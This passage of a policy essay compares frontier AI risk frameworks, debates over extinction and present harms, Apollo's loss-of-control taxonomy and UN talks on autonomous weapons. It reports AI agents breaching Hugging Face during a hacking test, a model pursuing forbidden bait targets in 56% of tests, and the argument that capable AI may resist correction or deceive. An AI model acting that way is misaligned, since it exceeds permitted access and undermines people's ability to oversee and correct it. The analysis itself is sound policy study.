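OpenAI's criteria require a disaster to be plausible but set no minimum probability. OpenAI is therefore using a hazard, the capability, as a proxy for the risk. In ordinary risk management, as in the EU's code of practice, an organisation compares its estimate of the risk with a limit it chose beforehand. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that safety practices for frontier AI often fit badly with these established methods and may even undermine them. OpenAI has a decent excuse,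 because nobody has accident statistics for AI-assisted pandemics. But its standard for release is that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and outsiders can't tell from that how much danger remains.

### Three companies, three lists

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework share a basic design but differ in content. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced Google DeepMind's recent changes to the framework in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, a post the company updated in April 2026. A GovAI team member reviewed the framework's latest version in the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

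| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers with thresholds | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI systems in high-stakes settings; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment |
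| Harm that counts | "Existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", for example | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | "Severe" harm, with a lower level for "significant" harm |
| Main additions | Regular reports on overall risk | Self-improvement as a separate category | Manipulation; early thresholds for weapons and for stealth |
| Main removals | The promise to contain its own risk whatever rivals do | Persuasion; nuclear and radiological weapons, now only a subject of research | None, though misalignment no longer has a domain of its own |

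An attack that killed 500 people would be a catastrophe under California's law but would not meet OpenAI's definition of "severe harm", and probably not Anthropic's definition of "catastrophic risk" either. Anthropic says it uses the term in its plain meaning and deals with legal definitions in separate documents. Its policy also has no threshold for cyberattacks, although Sacks compared its Mythos model to a cyber weapon. The GovAI commentary points out that Google DeepMind has not clearly explained how a significant attack with a biological weapon differs from a severe one.

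The companies disagree most clearly about persuasion. OpenAI took it off its own list of risks in 2025 because the harms did not fit its definition of severe, and because it thought many of the remedies lay with society as a whole. Other OpenAI rules still prohibit using its products for political manipulation. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a threshold for models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically in high-stakes settings. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for meeting legal requirements, has since covered harmful manipulation, evidently because the EU's code of practice requires signatories to assess it. OpenAI explains in the document that its own policy may define catastrophic risk differently.

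All three companies treat automated AI research as dangerous because it could produce new capabilities faster than people can check them, but their tests for it differ. One of Anthropic's tests is whether AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress. For example, if developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their algorithms three times as efficient, effective scale grows 3 × 3 = 9 times a year. Doubling the pace would fit two years of progress into one, for growth of 9 × 9 = 81 times. A comparable test for OpenAI's Critical level requires progress five times as fast as in 2024, sustained for several months. If both companies started from the same baseline, a threefold acceleration would meet Anthropic's test but fall well short of OpenAI's. Each company also has an alternative test based on whether AI can do its researchers' work.

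In July 2026 Anthropic added that a model would not cross the threshold merely by keeping AI progress steady while other sources of progress slowed. This is sensible if the worry is runaway acceleration, but it also means that AI could do most AI research without crossing the threshold.

### When the threshold depends on rivals

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk. The 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework lets the company lower its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, announce the change, and judge that lowering its safeguards does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Experts disagreed about the new version as a whole, and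 some praised its clearer categories.

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, arguing that if one careful company paused, the least careful ones would determine the pace of AI development. It still promises to delay a highly capable model in some cases, for example when it has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. GovAI judged it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow in practice. That is fair, but a competitor catching up can now make an unacceptable model acceptable, even if the model's capabilities haven't changed.

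OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that on 7 August the company had decided its model GPT-6 Astra might be Critical, the highest level, for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September. Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and turned them into a working attack. OpenAI released the model two days after confirming the rating, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), and planned to limit the most advanced hacking functions to selected users.

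It is debatable whether OpenAI followed its own guideline. In response to Astra's Critical rating, it paused some training for two weeks, held back larger runs for longer, and continued smaller ones under stricter controls, but it still released the model. OpenAI estimated that monitoring increased the computing power needed for the monitored work by about 20%. In tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into forbidden hacking assistance, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Further filters were in place for attempts that Astra didn't refuse.

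The framework also left a gap. The July breach of Hugging Face happened while OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test, and OpenAI had not been monitoring every training run and test in which models used tools. In August, OpenAI acknowledged that it needed to go beyond its current framework. In late September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework to codify its new practices.

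### Extinction, present harm or normal technology

Company frameworks reflect one side of a long argument among researchers. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, and so did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

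The reasoning behind the statement is that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without being switched off, so a very capable system whose goal differed even slightly from what people wanted would have a reason to resist correction. If it was also better than people at planning and deception, it might succeed, and people would not get another chance to correct it. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say they expect extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods. Bengio is much less certain, but thinks even a small chance of extinction justifies strong precautions.

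Other researchers focus on people whom AI systems already harm. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Better training data can reduce such errors, but it would not answer the objection to surveillance, because more accurate face recognition makes it easier to track protesters. When an open letter called for a six-month pause in AI development in 2023, Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors replied that it focused on hypothetical dangers and left out actual ones. They listed the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data, and the concentration of power. They attributed harm to what people and companies do with automated systems, and argued that describing the machine as the agent lets those people escape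 blame.

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Those technologies changed the world but took decades to spread because organisations had to reorganise around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same delay to give societies time to adapt to AI. They argue that safety depends mostly on the context in which a model is used. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or fraud, so they consider the recipient's spam filter a better defence. They accept that AI carries serious risks, including inequality and misuse. They prefer to make societies resilient to misuse, and worry that restricting powerful models to a few companies would create a single point of failure.

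These positions can produce three different accounts of the same event. To someone worried about extinction, the Hugging Face breach is a warning that a system may break out of its confinement in pursuit of a test score. Someone who holds the present-harms view can answer that OpenAI is responsible because it chose to run a hacking test on machines with a route to the internet. Someone who sees AI as a normal technology would stress that engineers responded by isolating the machines, restricting network access and changing the training.

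OpenAI later rebuilt the hardest tasks from that test and added forbidden targets as bait. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its usual safeguards off, went after the bait in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Training and better controls can apparently remove a failure that engineers have already seen. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view of ordinary accidents, but it is much weaker evidence against the concern of Yudkowsky and Soares, who fear a first failure that leaves nobody able to fix it.

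### Does fear of catastrophe crowd out other concerns?

Researchers who prioritize present harms often complain that talk of extinction distracts the public from discrimination and surveillance. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested this claim in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They published the results in 2025 as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read headlines about its benefits or about present problems such as bias and misinformation. The participants then rated how much various dangers worried them.

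The headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. Participants were more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, in which a person can only worry a fixed amount.

The experiment with headlines is weaker evidence about institutions than about readers, because it could not detect one risk crowding out another within a fixed budget. A reader can worry about both bias and bioweapons, but a laboratory with twenty testers has to decide how many work on each. Britain's AI institute dropped bias when it turned to security, although the government's main reason was national security, not extinction.

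### Two texts that rivals could support

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 experts helped to write. Its second full edition appeared in February 2026. The report summarises research on general-purpose AI without recommending particular policies. Its stated subject is "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. It covers misuse (including fraud, manipulation, cyberattacks and weapons), malfunctions (unreliable systems and loss of control), and wider effects on jobs and human autonomy. Where experts disagree, as they do about the likelihood of losing control, the report describes the disagreement without settling it.

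This wording lets people who doubt that machines will ever escape control support a report that discusses the possibility. It also disadvantages those most concerned with present harms. The 2025 edition had separate sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, and the 2026 edition does not. The writers presented the narrower scope partly as a way to complement the UN's scientific panel, which has a broader remit.

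More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of the report's advisory panel. *Time* listed Britain, China and the European Union among the backers. It also reported that the United States had declined to back this edition, which Bengio confirmed. Nominating a panel member doesn't commit a government to any of the report's findings.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* drew on a meeting that Singapore organised in May. Casper and Mindermann (2026), two of its lead writers, describe it as a scientific consensus on research priorities, "not a policy document". It is easier to agree on what to study than on what to forbid, and the writers argue that competitors lose little by sharing much of this research. The summary for policymakers covers weapons, loss of control, child sexual abuse images, harm to users' mental health, and the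 reliability of AI agents, which it describes as a condition for businesses to adopt them. The list is broad enough for people with quite different fears to support it.

The contributors include Bengio and Max Tegmark, who have both warned of extinction, and Rumman Chowdhury, known for her work on algorithmic bias. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind took part, as did employees of Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. Staff from the British, Japanese and Korean AI institutes, the EU's AI Office, India's technology ministry and a Chinese state research academy also contributed, but nobody from an American government agency did. All contributed in a personal capacity, so no government can be said to endorse the text except Singapore's, which convened the meeting and helped write the text.

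### "Loss of control" among specialists

California's law, the EU's code and the Chinese framework all discuss loss of control. Apollo Research, which tests advanced models for deceptive behaviour, looked for a common definition of the term when writing *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) and did not find one. It found that some definitions refer to losing reliable direction or oversight of a system, and others to having no clear way to regain control. Some implicitly include failures that already happen, while others apply only to very advanced or superintelligent AI. Definitions from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity offered little help because they vary just as much.

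Apollo's researchers then turned from definitions to scenarios. They reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and governments, extracted 12 concrete scenarios, and compared them by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it starts). They proposed three degrees:

| Degree | Severity | Can people stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, below the level of economic damage that American agencies treat as a national event | Yes |
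| Bounded loss of control | Great damage or suffering | With difficulty, and perhaps at great cost |
| Strict loss of control | Human extinction | No |

The July breach would probably count as a deviation on Apollo's scale. Burnham and the *Qiushi* essayist had in mind something much closer to the severe end. A law using Apollo's terms could require a company to report a deviation within days and reserve emergency powers for bounded loss of control.

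The scale has no category for a permanent AI takeover that people survive without any power to change their situation. It would be too persistent for the middle category, and the strictest one requires extinction. Many people who fear loss of control consider such a takeover nearly as bad as extinction. Apollo calls its taxonomy approximate, and the boundary between these categories would need refining before anyone wrote it into law.

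### Do companies define risk to suit themselves?

Critics accuse AI companies of emphasising dangers that make them look good. In their view, warning that a model could help to end civilisation implies that the product is remarkable and that only a company with the best researchers could be trusted to handle it. Defining risk in terms of discrimination, working conditions or market power would draw attention to how the companies do business. A definition that treats openly released models as the danger also favours firms that sell access to closed ones.

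The evidence on present harms is mixed. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies for any acknowledgement of 24 AI risks. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals people did not intend. So developers in general do not use talk of catastrophe to hide present harms. However, the study covers only listed companies and omits several makers of the most capable models. Companies may also acknowledge a risk only as a formality.

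Another of the study's results supports the critics more. Almost no company acknowledged the risk of power concentrating among those who control advanced AI, which experts in a companion survey had judged one of the most severe risks. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's lists of dangerous capabilities also omit it. Anthropic's list is a partial exception, because its threshold for automated research mentions rapid disruption to the global balance of power.

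The accusation also applies to measurement. In late November 2026, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they would base the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other tests. OpenAI's published scores come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step. A limit based mainly on perplexity could therefore leave out much of what makes recent models powerful.

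The companies have several good replies. The UN panel and the Chinese standards committee, which have no reason to advertise American products, also address the dangers the companies chose. The companies' definitions have cost them money, as when OpenAI lost money through Astra's delays. Some definitions even treat the company itself as the threat. Anthropic expects the danger of sabotage by AI to arise soonest inside major AI companies, and recommends controls that would bind every employee of a developer, including the chief executive. A framework for catastrophic risk also need not cover bias and abuse, since the companies have other rules for those.

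These replies are fairly convincing about the choice of dangers but less so about who decides that a danger is under control. OpenAI's leadership can reject the advice of the company's safety group. Google DeepMind promises to consult outsiders only "as needed" and, according to the GovAI commentary, does not specify who can block a release. At Anthropic, the chief executive and one other officer normally decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, though the board and a separate trust must also approve a report that relies heavily on comparisons with rivals. Anthropic writes that it would probably be best for third parties to judge every frontier developer's safety arguments, including its own.

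## Autonomous weapons: a definition under negotiation

Governments need all 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers, to agree on a shared definition of an autonomous weapon, whereas an AI company can change its definition of danger alone. The parties agreed in 2013 to discuss the subject, met informally for three years and set up a formal group of experts in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group settled on a description only in September 2026, which makes this the longest-running attempt by states to negotiate an AI definition. The negotiations also cover military systems, which the EU's AI Act leaves out.

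The popular name "killer robots" is misleading. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that autonomy depends on what a weapon does, not what it looks like. A drone whose pilot chooses every target is not autonomous, and some autonomous weapons contain no AI. The American navy's Phalanx gun has detected, tracked and fired at incoming missiles without an operator's input since 1980.

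### Three definitions

US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, which applies to the department's own weapons, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ..." (quoted in Sari 2026, *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*). The definition expressly includes weapons that an operator can override. The directive allows weapons that meet this broad definition, but most need senior officials' approval before development and again before use. The department can waive that review when the military need is urgent.

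China set out its definition in position papers to the convention. A 2018 paper listed five traits, and a 2022 paper used them to separate "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from acceptable ones:

1. The weapon carries enough force to kill.
2. No human intervenes or has control during the whole task.
3. Nobody can stop it once it has started.
4. It kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets".
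5. It learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

The usual reading is that the traits are cumulative, so a weapon is unacceptable only if it has all five. An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous, as long as people keep control of it and can suspend it at any time.

The expert group worked from a "rolling text", a draft that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised as the talks went on. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the December version, describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still fits this description if a person set the target's parameters beforehand. By June 2026 the chair had added an exclusion for attacks in which the people responsible determine the specific target or group of targets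 themselves.

### A munition that can be recalled

A loitering munition is a flying bomb that circles over an area until it finds a target. Sari describes an Israeli one, the Harpy, which searches a predefined area for radar signals, compares them with a library of hostile ones, and attacks a match without further human approval. In a hypothetical case, a similar munition has a radio link that lets the operator call it back. The operator sends it to look for any radar of a certain type, and an hour later it finds one and dives.

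| Text | Is the munition covered? | Why | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| US directive | Yes | It chooses its target after activation, and the option of recall makes no difference | Usually a senior review |
| China's "unacceptable" category | No | An operator can stop it, it distinguishes between signals, and it does not learn | It is acceptable if people keep control |
| Expert group's rolling text | Yes | The operator chose a type of radar, but the munition chose the radar | Rules on lawful use and human control |

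In the Chinese text, the recall link is enough to take the munition out of the unacceptable category. The experts' rolling text instead lists timely deactivation among the measures states should use to keep control of a weapon that the definition already covers.

If the operator had instead picked out one known radar and sent the munition to destroy it, the weapon would also fall outside the expert group's description. The American directive would class a munition built only for such attacks as "semi-autonomous". The hard cases lie in between. In a session transcribed by the United Nations hours before the group adopted its report, in den Bosch explained how he read the exclusion. He said a "specific group of targets" meant, for example, a particular formation that the personnel had identified, but not a class of targets from which the weapon itself selects. The United Nations' *Group of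 Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records that Bangladesh had wanted the exclusion to require that a person choose every target within the group.

Ireland and Brazil worried that the longer a munition waits before striking, the less reliable the operator's original judgement becomes. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gives the example of a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers but is carrying ordinary passengers again by the time of the strike. In den Bosch responded with draft wording about the moment of engagement.

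India proposed covering only weapons "designed to" act autonomously. Under that test, the munition's maker could argue that it had designed the weapon to wait for a person's approval, even if a change of settings removed that step. The chair recorded that the group had considered such proposals and had not adopted them, so the definition depends on what a system can do. However, a capability test can cover defensive systems that have to react within seconds. The Czech delegation warned against automatically including air and missile defences, which few people have in mind when they call for a ban on killer robots.

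Delegates also argued over the word "lethal". South Korea and Australia were willing to specify "lethal force" in the main definition. Panama asked whether that would exclude a weapon that caused a civilian to lose a limb. The chair answered with a separate clause under which a lethal weapon still meets the definition when someone uses it without killing anyone.

### Why five traits would ban almost nothing

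If a weapon either has or lacks each of China's five traits, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations, and a cumulative test forbids only the one with all five. A designer can avoid the ban by leaving out any one trait, for example by adding an off switch.

The forbidden combination of traits is also the one armies want least, because a weapon that attacks regardless of the target, and that nobody can stop, may attack the troops who launched it. Using it would already be illegal, because the law of war prohibits indiscriminate attacks. The fifth trait, learning in the field, is probably the closest to where the technology is going. The rolling text covers that trait separately, with a provision for states to ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention.

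Requiring only one trait would make the definition too broad, since lethality alone would cover most weapons. The ICRC has proposed a middle course, which would prohibit autonomous weapons if people cannot adequately predict their effects or if they target people directly. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) argues that a tank or a military radar is a military object by nature, whereas a soldier may be wounded or trying to surrender. Under these proposals, an army could use the recallable munition against radars if its effects were predictable, but never against soldiers. China's list would treat the munition the same way whether it targeted radars or soldiers.

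The case for a narrow ban is that governments might accept it. The convention works by consensus, so major powers would have to consent to any ban on weapons they are already building. In 1995 its parties set a good precedent by banning lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, before any army used them routinely, while still allowing other military lasers. Diplomats could also widen a narrow ban later.

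The precedent only partly supports China's approach. The laser ban removed a weapon that states could have built and might have wanted, whereas the five traits describe one that hardly anyone would choose. A ban on such a weapon might also do some harm, because a government could present every weapon outside it as approved. In Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*, Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations attributes a calculated ambiguity to China, which says it favours a binding instrument once conditions have matured.

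### A broad description with light duties

In September the experts instead reached consensus by keeping a fairly broad description of autonomous weapons and weakening the provisions that follow from it. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The final text no longer mentions design and development, ethical considerations, or the predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability of weapons. It covers compliance with the law of war but not with other international law, such as human rights law.

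In den Bosch had already removed the December draft's instruction to states not to make or transfer weapons that nobody could use lawfully. He told another session of the expert group that some delegations would not accept "shall", because it sounded like a treaty, and that "should" risked weakening duties that states already have.

Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new obligations and that human control need not mean constant, direct control. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia told a meeting in September that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and that each state should choose its own methods of control. Russia also said that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. Le Poidevin (2026) had reported in March that the United States also considered existing law sufficient.

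This position is reasonable, since the law of war already applies to every weapon and a more accurate machine might hit fewer civilians than a frightened soldier does. But existing law leaves open when an operator must check a target. Commanders must do everything feasible to verify that what they attack is a military objective. Sari argues that nobody can fully discharge that duty when launching a weapon like the Harpy, because nobody yet knows which radar it will strike. The ICRC thinks the operator must complete the check before launch. Disagreement about something so basic casts doubt on the claim that current law is enough.

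The description also leaves out software that recommends targets to a person. Australia told the group that the text was not meant to capture such systems. Sari finds that these systems do much of the automated work in modern targeting. A system is therefore outside the definition even if an officer approves its suggestions every few seconds and never rejects one.

### The votes and the Review Conference

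Large majorities of states want to go further. In November 2023 the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 164 to 5, with 8 abstentions, for a resolution on the urgent need to address autonomous weapons, according to Computer Weekly's *UN disarmament body calls for global action on autonomous weapons*. In 2025 states asked the experts to finish their work "with a view to future negotiations", in a resolution that received 156 votes in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of campaign groups. On 29 October 2026 the committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. Support barely changed between 2023 and 2026, although the request became considerably stronger.

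Such resolutions aren't binding. The Review Conference that opened in Geneva on 16 November could have started treaty negotiations, but one objection was enough to prevent that. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026). The United States had proposed a five-year process towards a non-binding text, while the ICRC and campaigners wanted the work finished in one year.

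The talks ended after four in the morning on 21 November with a compromise that gives the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that the path to a treaty was still open (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Thirteen years after the first mandate, the parties have a working description but have not decided what kind of rule it is for.

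Some observers want willing states to negotiate elsewhere. Governments did this for the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines outright, which the United States, Russia and China have never joined. A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated this way could use the ICRC's wording, but it would leave out several of the countries most likely to build such weapons.

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) are less formal and cover military AI in general, including software that only advises. The third took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Reuters reported that 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed its 20 non-binding principles, which include human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons. The United States and China did not. About 60 countries, including the United States, had backed the previous summit's document in Seoul in 2024, so making the commitments non-binding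 has not been enough to keep governments' support.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

On 19 November, while delegates at the Geneva conference were still arguing, Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. The American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC afterwards that the two had agreed that people "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", using the administration's name for AI. He added that SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". Rediff (2026) sets his account beside Xinhua's, which describes a much more general aim. Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

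As VOA noted, no written statement released after the talks contained the understanding. Bessent also did not define "major military actions", and his two phrases lead to different conclusions about the recallable munition. Choosing which radar to destroy is a military decision, so a person would have to take part. But destroying one radar may not be a major action, in which case the munition could act alone. It is also unclear whether minor attacks by 500 such munitions would together count as a major action.

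"Involved" is just as loose, since the operator who launched the munition an hour earlier was involved in some sense. Cameroon's delegate had argued in Geneva that human involvement in designing and programming a weapon does not by itself establish meaningful control at the moment of force. The Shenzhen understanding, as Bessent described it, doesn't specify when the person must act or whether they must be able to refuse.

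Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. He thought China's army wanted AI partly to make decisions faster than its adversaries, which gives it a reason to limit the time humans spend on each decision. He conceded that researchers still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or escalate a war.

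In November 2024, Xi had made a narrower agreement with Biden that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments recorded it in their written accounts of the meeting. It covers a single decision that everyone can recognise, and it would not apply to the munition.

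## Whether strategic competition shapes the definitions

China's five-trait definition of an unacceptable weapon would rule out hardly anything an army wants to build, which suggests that governments may define danger to suit themselves. Dong Ting (2025) makes this argument about AI in general in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, an essay that Tsinghua University republished. The essay tries to explain why experts from rival countries keep agreeing that AI may threaten human survival, yet continue to compete.

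### A contest over definitions

Dong argues that because nobody can prove to everyone whether the greatest danger is mass unemployment, biased algorithms or a superintelligent takeover, each government and company is free to stress the danger that suits its interests. That choice then influences the science, because people look for technical threats that match an account of the risk they have already settled on, or design rules first and then describe the problem those rules would solve. In Dong's view, whoever gets a definition accepted as "scientific consensus" gains influence over markets, technology and even the world order.

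In Dong's account, the United States stresses existential risks from frontier models, which makes Silicon Valley both the source of the danger and an indispensable partner in controlling it. Europe stresses ethics and trustworthy AI, where it can draw on its experience with data protection. China calls AI safety a global public good, which challenges Western dominance. Companies similarly promote the safety methods they are best at. Dong still wants solid safeguards however people define the risks, and doesn't conclude that the dangers are imaginary.

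The American example was already out of date when Dong published it in September 2025. It fits the Bletchley summit and several AI companies, but Trump had revoked Biden's order by then, and his officials had shifted their focus to "demonstrable risks". *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) quotes Vice President Vance's remark in February 2025 that the AI future "will not be won by hand-wringing about safety". The European example fits the AI Act's rules on products better than its rules on systemic risk. The Chinese example describes Beijing's diplomacy fairly well, but not the minister of state security's list of risks, which puts political security first.

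There is also a gap in the reasoning. Governments can fail to cooperate even when they agree completely about the danger. Suppose two of them accept that a race carries a 10% chance of a disaster that would cost each of them 100 units. The chance is 6% if only one of them races and 2% if neither does. A government that races alone also gains 10 units from its lead, and the other loses 10. The expected results are:

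| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A −2, B −2 | A −16, B +4 |
| **A races** | A +4, B −16 | A −10, B −10 |

Each government does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up 8 units worse off than if both had slowed down. This happens even though they agree on every number in the table. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) fear a real race of this kind. They argue that it could end in defeat, war or a superintelligence that nobody controls, and that China does not yet appear determined to race to build one. If they are right, the United States could start a race by preparing for one, even if neither country has manipulated a definition.

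Dong's argument is also hard to refute. When the party journal *Qiushi* warned that AI could threaten human survival, a supporter could say that China wanted to restrain the American leaders in AI. If the journal had dismissed the danger, the same supporter could have said that China was protecting its own companies. To test the argument, one has to decide beforehand what evidence would count against it.

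### Three other explanations

An alternative explanation is institutional habit. Officials tend to treat a new problem as a kind they already know how to handle, so those who certify machinery will want to certify AI.

Another explanation is that people sincerely disagree. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three groups. The first believes that whoever builds superintelligence first will be able to dominate everyone else. The second believes that nobody will be able to control it, and that humanity will probably die out or lose its power for good. The third believes that AI will replace people in many jobs without overturning the economic or military order. The first two groups expect similarly fast progress and differ mainly over whether the builders can keep control. Someone who thinks they can will regard a Chinese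 lead as the gravest risk, while someone who thinks they can't will see little value in anyone's lead. The boundaries are loose, though, and many experts hedge between the groups.

The third alternative is domestic politics, in which leaders define AI risk to please voters and donors or to defeat opponents at home. The four explanations lead to different expectations:

| Explanation | When definitions should change | What else should be true |
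|---|---|---|
| Strategic competition | When a country or company gains or loses ground | Rivals stress different dangers and rarely admit anything costly |
| Institutional habit | Slowly, whatever rivals do | New rules resemble the same country's old ones |
| Sincere disagreement | When new evidence appears | Experts in the same country disagree, and some make costly admissions |
| Domestic politics | After elections or changes of leader | Parties disagree although they face the same foreign rival |

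More than one explanation can be true. Habit and competition are especially hard to separate in Europe, because a government that does what it has always done is also using the skills that give it an advantage.

### The words around "safety"

The best statistical evidence for habit comes from Guo and Zhang, whose official texts date from 2023 to 2025. They recorded which terms shared a 15-word window as it moved along each text, and used three measures. Degree centrality is the share of other terms to which a term is linked. Eigenvector centrality gives more credit for links to terms that are themselves well connected. The third measure, normalised pointwise mutual information, compares how often two words share a window with how often they would do so by chance:

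score = log₂[P(*x*,*y*) / (P(*x*)P(*y*))] ÷ −log₂P(*x*,*y*)

P(*x*) is the proportion of windows that contain word *x*, and P(*x*,*y*) the proportion that contain both words. A score of 0 means that the words meet only as often as chance would produce, and 1 means that they always appear together. The word most closely tied to "safety", or to *anquan* in Chinese, was different in each place:

| Texts | Closest word | Score | Windows with that word | Of these, windows that also contain "safety" or *anquan* |
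|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Health | 0.517 | 975 | 715 |
| United States | Robustness | 0.383 | 15 | 14 |
| China | Stability | 0.242 | 135 | 128 |

Guo and Zhang conclude that each government regulates AI through its existing institutions. The EU certifies a product, the United States improves a system's performance, and China protects social order. Guo and Zhang argue that rivalry can't fully explain the differing definitions, because the three are regulating different things under the same name.

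The European result is solid, since "health" appears dozens of times. The American link between "safety" and "robustness" is not reliable because it seems to come from a single mention, and a word that occurs once can appear in 15 windows as they slide past it. "Stability" occurs perhaps nine times in the Chinese texts. Its score is low only because *anquan* is so common there that the two words would often share a window by chance. It is therefore unwise to compare the sizes of the three scores.

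The only American document that the study names is Biden's Executive Order 14110, so its American results apply to an administration that has left office. For that administration, the results count against Dong's claim. The American terms with the highest eigenvector centrality were education (0.437), employment (0.401) and finance (0.401), all areas of everyday harm, and "frontier model" is not among the leading terms. Because the study treats three years as a single period, it can show that governments define AI risk differently, but not whether they change their definitions when their rivals do so.

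### When definitions changed

The change of American president in 2025 comes close to a natural experiment, because the rival, China, stayed the same. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that Trump's first administration began the controls on chip exports in 2020, that Biden's expanded them four times, and that both presidents wanted to keep the American lead. Yet Biden's order warned of discrimination and disinformation, and Trump's officials dropped both. The election can explain that difference, but competition with China can't, since it was constant. Competition better explains why the danger of falling behind replaced those concerns.

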